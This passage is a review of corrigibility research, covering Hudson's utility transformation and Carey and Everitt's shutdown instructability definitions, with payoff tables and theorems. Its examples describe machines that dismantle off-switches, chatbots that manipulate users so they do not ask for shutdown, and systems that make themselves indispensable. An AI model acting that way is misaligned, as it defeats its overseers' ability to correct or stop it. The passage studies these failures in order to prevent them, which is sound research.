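| Do the task, accept an order to stop | 0 | 10.1 |

Hudson proves that this works for any goal that does not include avoiding correction for its own sake. Until a correction arrives, the machine performs as well as it would have under the original goal, provided that the rest of the world does not treat it differently because of its goal.

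The machine still has an incentive to stop despite the sign error, because the same faulty estimate is included in the reward for either choice. A machine that wrongly values the risky action at 54 receives 54 for refusing to stop and 54.1 for stopping. This is a clear improvement on Carey's faulty value learning system, which always expected to lose by stopping.

But Hudson's machine can still fail in the version of Carey's game where avoiding the button brings a small gain. If the switch contains parts worth 0.5 to the machine, dismantling it and accepting orders that can no longer arrive is worth 10.6, compared with 10.1 for accepting orders and leaving the switch intact. Hudson's definition would count this as corrigible, since the machine would take the parts whether or not anyone could correct it. Hudson advises designers to set up the correction signal so that the machine loses value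 by disrupting it, which means they have to create the small incentive Carey wanted when they build the switch.

An extension covers agents that the machine creates. It penalises the machine for creating agents that are not corrigible, and lets it refuse corrections to its descendants on the same terms as corrections to itself. The designer has to know which actions create such agents, but Hudson acknowledges that this will be difficult in practice.

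Hudson tested the transformation in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent on its way to a goal could disable tiles that sent shutdown commands, and was meant to disable only those that sent improper ones. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents trained in other ways, including one with a hard-coded rule to accept proper commands, almost never did. In the second, picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a correction to the agent's goal. An agent with a large reward for being corrected did nearly as well overall as the transformed one, but it often ignored ripe fruit beside it to seek a correction, much as Carey's machine shuts itself down when the reward for shutdown is too large.

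The proposals differ most on manipulation. Hudson's transformation leaves honesty to the original goal, so a machine whose task rewards manipulation could still mislead the human, as in Example 25. Nayebi penalises false statements directly and relies on the side-effects score to catch statements that are true but misleading. Nayebi's proof that people benefit overall still assumes a vigilant human.

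Neither proof covers Carey's other kind of error, in which the machine gives two different actions the same label. Nayebi's machine has to distinguish waiting from acting, and Hudson's has to distinguish accepting a correction from refusing it. If a bug gives both actions the same label, the machine scores them equally, and the reward for deference doesn't affect which one it performs.

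## Carey's later definitions of human control

In 2019 Carey and Tom Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed whether causal models could help with problems in AI safety. Their main tool became the causal influence diagram, a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the machine's decisions, the quantity it tries to maximise and anything else that matters, and an arrow runs from each node to whatever it directly affects. For shutdown, the important chain runs from the machine's early behaviour to the human's instruction, the machine's response, whether it shuts down, and how well the human does. Carey could use the diagram to ask whether an instruction affects the machine, and whether the machine gains by influencing the instruction.

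In his 2024 thesis, Carey treats these as two kinds of incentive. A machine has a response incentive on an instruction if the instruction affects its decision under every optimal policy, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. It has an instrumental control incentive if it can raise its expected score by influencing the instruction. A controllable machine should have the response incentive but not the control incentive. A third term, impact incentive, also covers influence that is only a side effect. For example, an indifferent machine might manipulate someone for an unrelated reward, and as a result she fails to order a shutdown.

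If no chain of arrows in the diagram leads from the machine's decision through the instruction to its score, the machine cannot gain by influencing the instruction, whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. Such a chain makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one. The sound and faulty machines in Carey's 2017 games fit the same diagram, because flipping a sign changes a formula but not the arrows, yet only the sound machine responds to orders. A definition of control therefore has to refer to probabilities and payoffs as well as arrows.

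### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt supplied such a definition in 2023. They cite the 2017 result as one reason that CIRL falls short: if a machine's prior is inaccurate, it may ignore the very instructions that were supposed to correct it. ("Inaccurate prior" is a loose label here, since the main 2017 games have a faulty reward function.)

Their running example is a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Half of users value the conversation. Continuing is worth 1 to them and −1 to the other half, and shutting down is worth 0 to everyone. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user, which in this model reverses the request she makes. It then obeys the request or does the opposite.

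Here, *H* = 0 means a request to shut down, *S* = 0 means that the machine and any agents it has created shut down, and *U* is the value of the outcome to the human. A policy is shutdown instructable if it has three properties.

Obedience means that P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. As in causal indifference, the "do" means the request arrives whether or not this human would have made it, so an obedient machine must stop even for requests it would never expect.

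Vigilance requires the human to ask for shutdown whenever her information implies that shutdown would be better for her than the machine's actual policy. Manipulation prevented this in Example 25. A vigilant human may also ask when she doesn't need to, so someone who knows nothing about the machine can be vigilant by always asking. Better information lets her stay vigilant with fewer requests.

Caution means that the human's expected value if the machine shuts down is at least 0, the neutral baseline. Without it, a machine could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose it acts so that the human's expected value is -3 if it keeps running and -5 if she stops it. A vigilant human then has no reason to stop it, and an obedient machine never receives a shutdown order, but she is still 3 below the baseline.

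All four of the chatbot's main policies are cautious, since shutdown is always worth 0. They differ in other respects:

| Policy | User who values the chat | User who doesn't | Average | Obedient? | User vigilant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, obey | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate, obey | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | Yes | No |
| Don't manipulate, do the opposite | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | No | Yes |
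| Manipulate, do the opposite | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | No | Yes |

The last row looks odd because the machine has tricked the user who dislikes the chat into asking it to continue. She still counts as vigilant because the definition depends on what the machine will actually do. It will stop anyway, so she loses nothing by not asking it to.

The three properties together guarantee that the human's expected outcome is not negative. To see why, divide the situations she might be in according to what she knows. In some of them the machine's policy looks worse for her than shutdown. A vigilant human asks for shutdown there and an obedient machine stops, so she gets exactly the value of shutdown. In the remaining situations the policy is at least as good for her as shutdown, by definition. Averaged over all of them,

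E[*U*] ≥ E[*U* if the machine shuts down] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution. Because the guarantee is about an average, a shutdown instructable machine can still leave her worse off on a particular occasion.

The proof does not involve the machine's objective or beliefs, unlike the theorems about the off-switch game, which describe what a machine with a correct model would choose to do. Carey and Everitt point out that a behavioural definition is also easier to test than one about intentions, since nobody has to inspect the machine's workings. But it permits some manipulation that the 2015 definition of corrigibility forbids. For example, a machine could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would have no need to stop it as long as the net effect was good.

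### Stopping without being told

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. Carey and Everitt consider an alternative, shutdown alignment, in which the machine stops whenever stopping would leave the human better off, whether or not she asks it to. Every shutdown instructable policy is also shutdown aligned, and a shutdown aligned policy that is also cautious has the same guarantee that the human's average utility will not be negative.

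The converse fails, and the chatbot that manipulates and then disobeys is a counterexample. It manipulates the user into requesting the opposite of what she wants, infers from that request what she values, and does the opposite of what she asks. It therefore stops when she wants it to stop and continues when she wants to talk, so it is shutdown aligned and scores 1/2, the same as the chatbot that leaves people alone and obeys. This works only because it knows exactly how its manipulation affects her.

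### Where uncertainty fits

In the off-switch game, the machine's uncertainty was the whole reason for it to defer. In the 2023 paper it is one condition among several. Theorem 10 gives four conditions under which a shutdown aligned machine must also be weakly shutdown instructable, meaning that the human is vigilant, the machine is cautious, and it obeys every shutdown request that she actually makes:

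1. The machine does not shut down in every case.
2. Its own decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. If there is any chance that the human asks for shutdown or fails to be vigilant, then nothing the machine could observe would rule out that she is better off if it stops.
4. It is cautious.

Suppose a machine met these conditions but ignored some of her requests to stop. Since it does not always stop, it continues after at least one observation, and stopping at that point might have been better for her. A shutdown aligned machine cannot take that risk, so if it cannot determine when to stop, it has to follow her requests.

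Proposition 18 gives conditions under which CIRL is shutdown aligned. The machine must be able to learn the human's values with certainty from what it observes, and its decision must determine whether it shuts down. The human must not ask for shutdown when continuing would be better, and the machine must know everything she bases her request on. Carey and Everitt combine this with Theorem 10 to explain why CIRL "can be a path to shutdown instructability", though they concede the assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

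The two sets of conditions are almost incompatible. A machine that knows the human's values and all her information also knows whether she is better off if it stops. Theorem 10 requires that stopping might be better after every possible observation, which for a machine with no uncertainty means that stopping is better every time. The machine would then always have to stop, which the theorem's first condition excludes. Both sets can hold only if the human is always vigilant and never asks for shutdown, in which case the machine obeys all her shutdown requests trivially, because there are none.

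The well-behaved chatbot illustrates the conflict. It doesn't manipulate, so it learns exactly what the user values from her request. When she asks it to continue, it is certain that stopping would be worse for her. Because half of all users ask for shutdown, this certainty violates Theorem 10's uncertainty condition. The chatbot is shutdown instructable anyway, but the theorem doesn't explain why. Together, the two results leave CIRL with a version of the problem of fully updated deference. The machine has to resolve its uncertainty to be sure of stopping at the right times, but it has to remain uncertain for the theorem to guarantee that it obeys.

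Both results also assume that the machine uses the correct model of the problem. The errors in Carey's 2017 games are errors in that model.

### Trusting the wrong model of a person

Example 26 in the 2023 paper shows the effect of such an error about how people respond to manipulation. A human is equally likely to want option 0, 1 or 2, where 0 means shutting down. Shutting down is worth 0 to her. Continuing is worth 1 to her if the machine chooses the option she wants and −1 if it chooses another.

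The human reports her preference accurately unless the machine manipulates her. Manipulation shifts her report along the list, by one place in one model (0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0) and by two places in the other. A machine that knows the size of the shift can reverse it and recover what she wants. The manipulation also benefits her somewhat when the machine continues, so a CIRL machine that is confident it can reverse the shift has a reason to manipulate her.

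Suppose the benefit is 0.1. The human's average payoffs are then:

| Machine's policy | Report really shifts one place | Report really shifts two places |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate, assume a one-place shift | 0.73 | −0.6 |
| Manipulate, assume a two-place shift | −0.6 | 0.73 |
| Don't manipulate, obey | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When the machine has the right model, it shuts down in the one case in three where she wants it to, and she gets 1.1 in each of the other two. When it has the wrong model, it shuts down in one of the cases where she wanted it to continue. In the other two cases, it continues with an option she didn't want, and she gets −0.9 in each.

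Carey and Everitt give the score for trusting the wrong model as −2/3, which is the limit as the benefit of manipulation approaches zero. But their printed payoffs set the benefit at 1, which would cancel the loss and make the score 0. Their text also describes the second human as accurate even when manipulated, but the figure shows the two-place shift, and only the shift fits the policies they list.

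With a benefit of 0.1, manipulation looks worthwhile to a CIRL machine only if it is more than 95 per cent sure which model is right. A machine that was properly uncertain about how people react would not manipulate her. As in 2017, the harm comes from unjustified confidence. The obedient policy avoids this harm because it works equally well under both models, so the machine does not have to choose between them.

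### Changing one's mind

A policy that does well for someone with one set of values might do badly if her values were different. Alexander Turner, another alignment researcher, used this idea in 2020 to define non-obstruction. A policy is non-obstructive over a range of changes in the human's values and behaviour if, after each change, she would do at least as well as under shutdown. Turner suggested that non-obstruction was an underlying reason to want corrigible machines, and Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it.

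Theorem 14 largely confirms that suggestion. A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. One direction follows from the argument for the guarantee above. If the human is still vigilant after the change and the machine still obeys, she does at least as well as under shutdown. For the other direction, Carey and Everitt construct, for any machine that might disobey or leave the human not vigilant, a set of values under which that lapse is arbitrarily bad. This is why the definition requires probability 1. A machine that would ignore even one kind of order, including one the human currently never gives, would fail a human whose values led her to give it.

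The manipulative chatbot fails this test. If its user becomes immune to manipulation but keeps the same values, she now asks for what she really wants, and the chatbot still does the opposite. Her average falls from 1/2 to −1/2, whereas shutdown would have given her 0. Carey and Everitt's own example is a user who comes to care only about being obeyed.

The theorem bears directly on Carey's 2017 argument because a machine whose policy stays fixed while the human's values vary is in the same position as a machine that is wrong about her values. Obedience and vigilance protect her in both cases, whereas shutdown alignment protects her only while the machine is right about her values.

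Non-obstruction has two gaps. First, it compares the outcome with shutdown instead of the neutral baseline, so the machine that made itself indispensable passes because its outcome of −3 is better than the −5 from shutting it down. Second, it covers only changes that preserve vigilance. A user who enjoys the chatbot counts as vigilant even if she never asks it to stop. If she came to dislike it and still didn't ask, the guarantee in Theorem 14 would not cover her.

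### From a definition to an algorithm

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that turns the definition into constraints. The machine chooses the policy that maximises its ordinary reward, but only among policies under which

- the human is vigilant with probability 1,
- the machine shuts down with probability 1 if told to, and
- the human's expected value under shutdown is at least 0.

If any policy meets all three constraints, the algorithm returns one that is shutdown instructable. It will not accept a violation in exchange for more task reward. For example, the chatbot could not manipulate a user into staying and then obey her, however much extra conversation that produced.

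They raise the main objection themselves, which is that vigilance and caution both refer to *U*, the human's true values. A designer who could write down *U* could build a machine to maximise it, and instructions would be much less useful. Corrigibility was supposed to help when the machine's version of *U* is wrong, so an algorithm that needs the right version is not a satisfactory solution.

The sign error from 2017 does not affect the obedience constraint, which contains no payoffs. The machine stops when told to, even if it calculates that stopping is a mistake. The error does defeat the vigilance constraint, because the faulty machine calculates that the human never needs to stop it and therefore counts her as vigilant whatever she does. It could then mislead her about the danger without, by its own calculation, violating the constraint.

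Designers might approximate the two value-laden conditions without knowing *U*. Carey and Everitt suggest supporting vigilance by having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, training the machine to explain the consequences of its plans, and using interpretability tools to detect lies. They suggest supporting caution by rewarding actions whose effects are small or reversible. They expect some of these methods not to meet a standard as strict as probability 1, and they leave open how close would be enough. Even obedience requires the machine to understand what shutting down involves. Cutting the power may be dangerous if the machine runs an electricity network, and it won't stop work the machine has handed to other agents.

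### The limits Carey acknowledges

Carey reprints the 2023 paper as a chapter of his thesis, where he identifies vigilance as the main remaining problem. He writes that the field still needs a theory of how to assure it, and in particular of how to give a machine an incentive to supply its overseer with all the information she needs.

The work is theoretical, with worked examples but no experiments on AI systems. Carey counts only a handful of later attempts to use his incentive concepts in practice, and one reason he gives is that designers need to know what causes what. To stop a recommender system from manipulating its users' preferences, for instance, they would need either the system's own model of that manipulation or data on how preferences change when nobody interferes. Most leading systems did not use explicit causal models when he wrote, and the data can be expensive. There is a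 theoretical argument that any agent that can handle a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Carey replies that real systems are not that general, and that whatever they have learned may be spread across millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read or change it.

He also concedes that his graphical methods can show whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is. Strength is hard to measure because his definitions of incentives compare what happens in one world with what would have happened in another, and no experiment can observe both. A tester can check obedience, by contrast, by sending a shutdown order at an arbitrary moment and seeing whether the machine stops, although no finite number of trials can establish that it always will.
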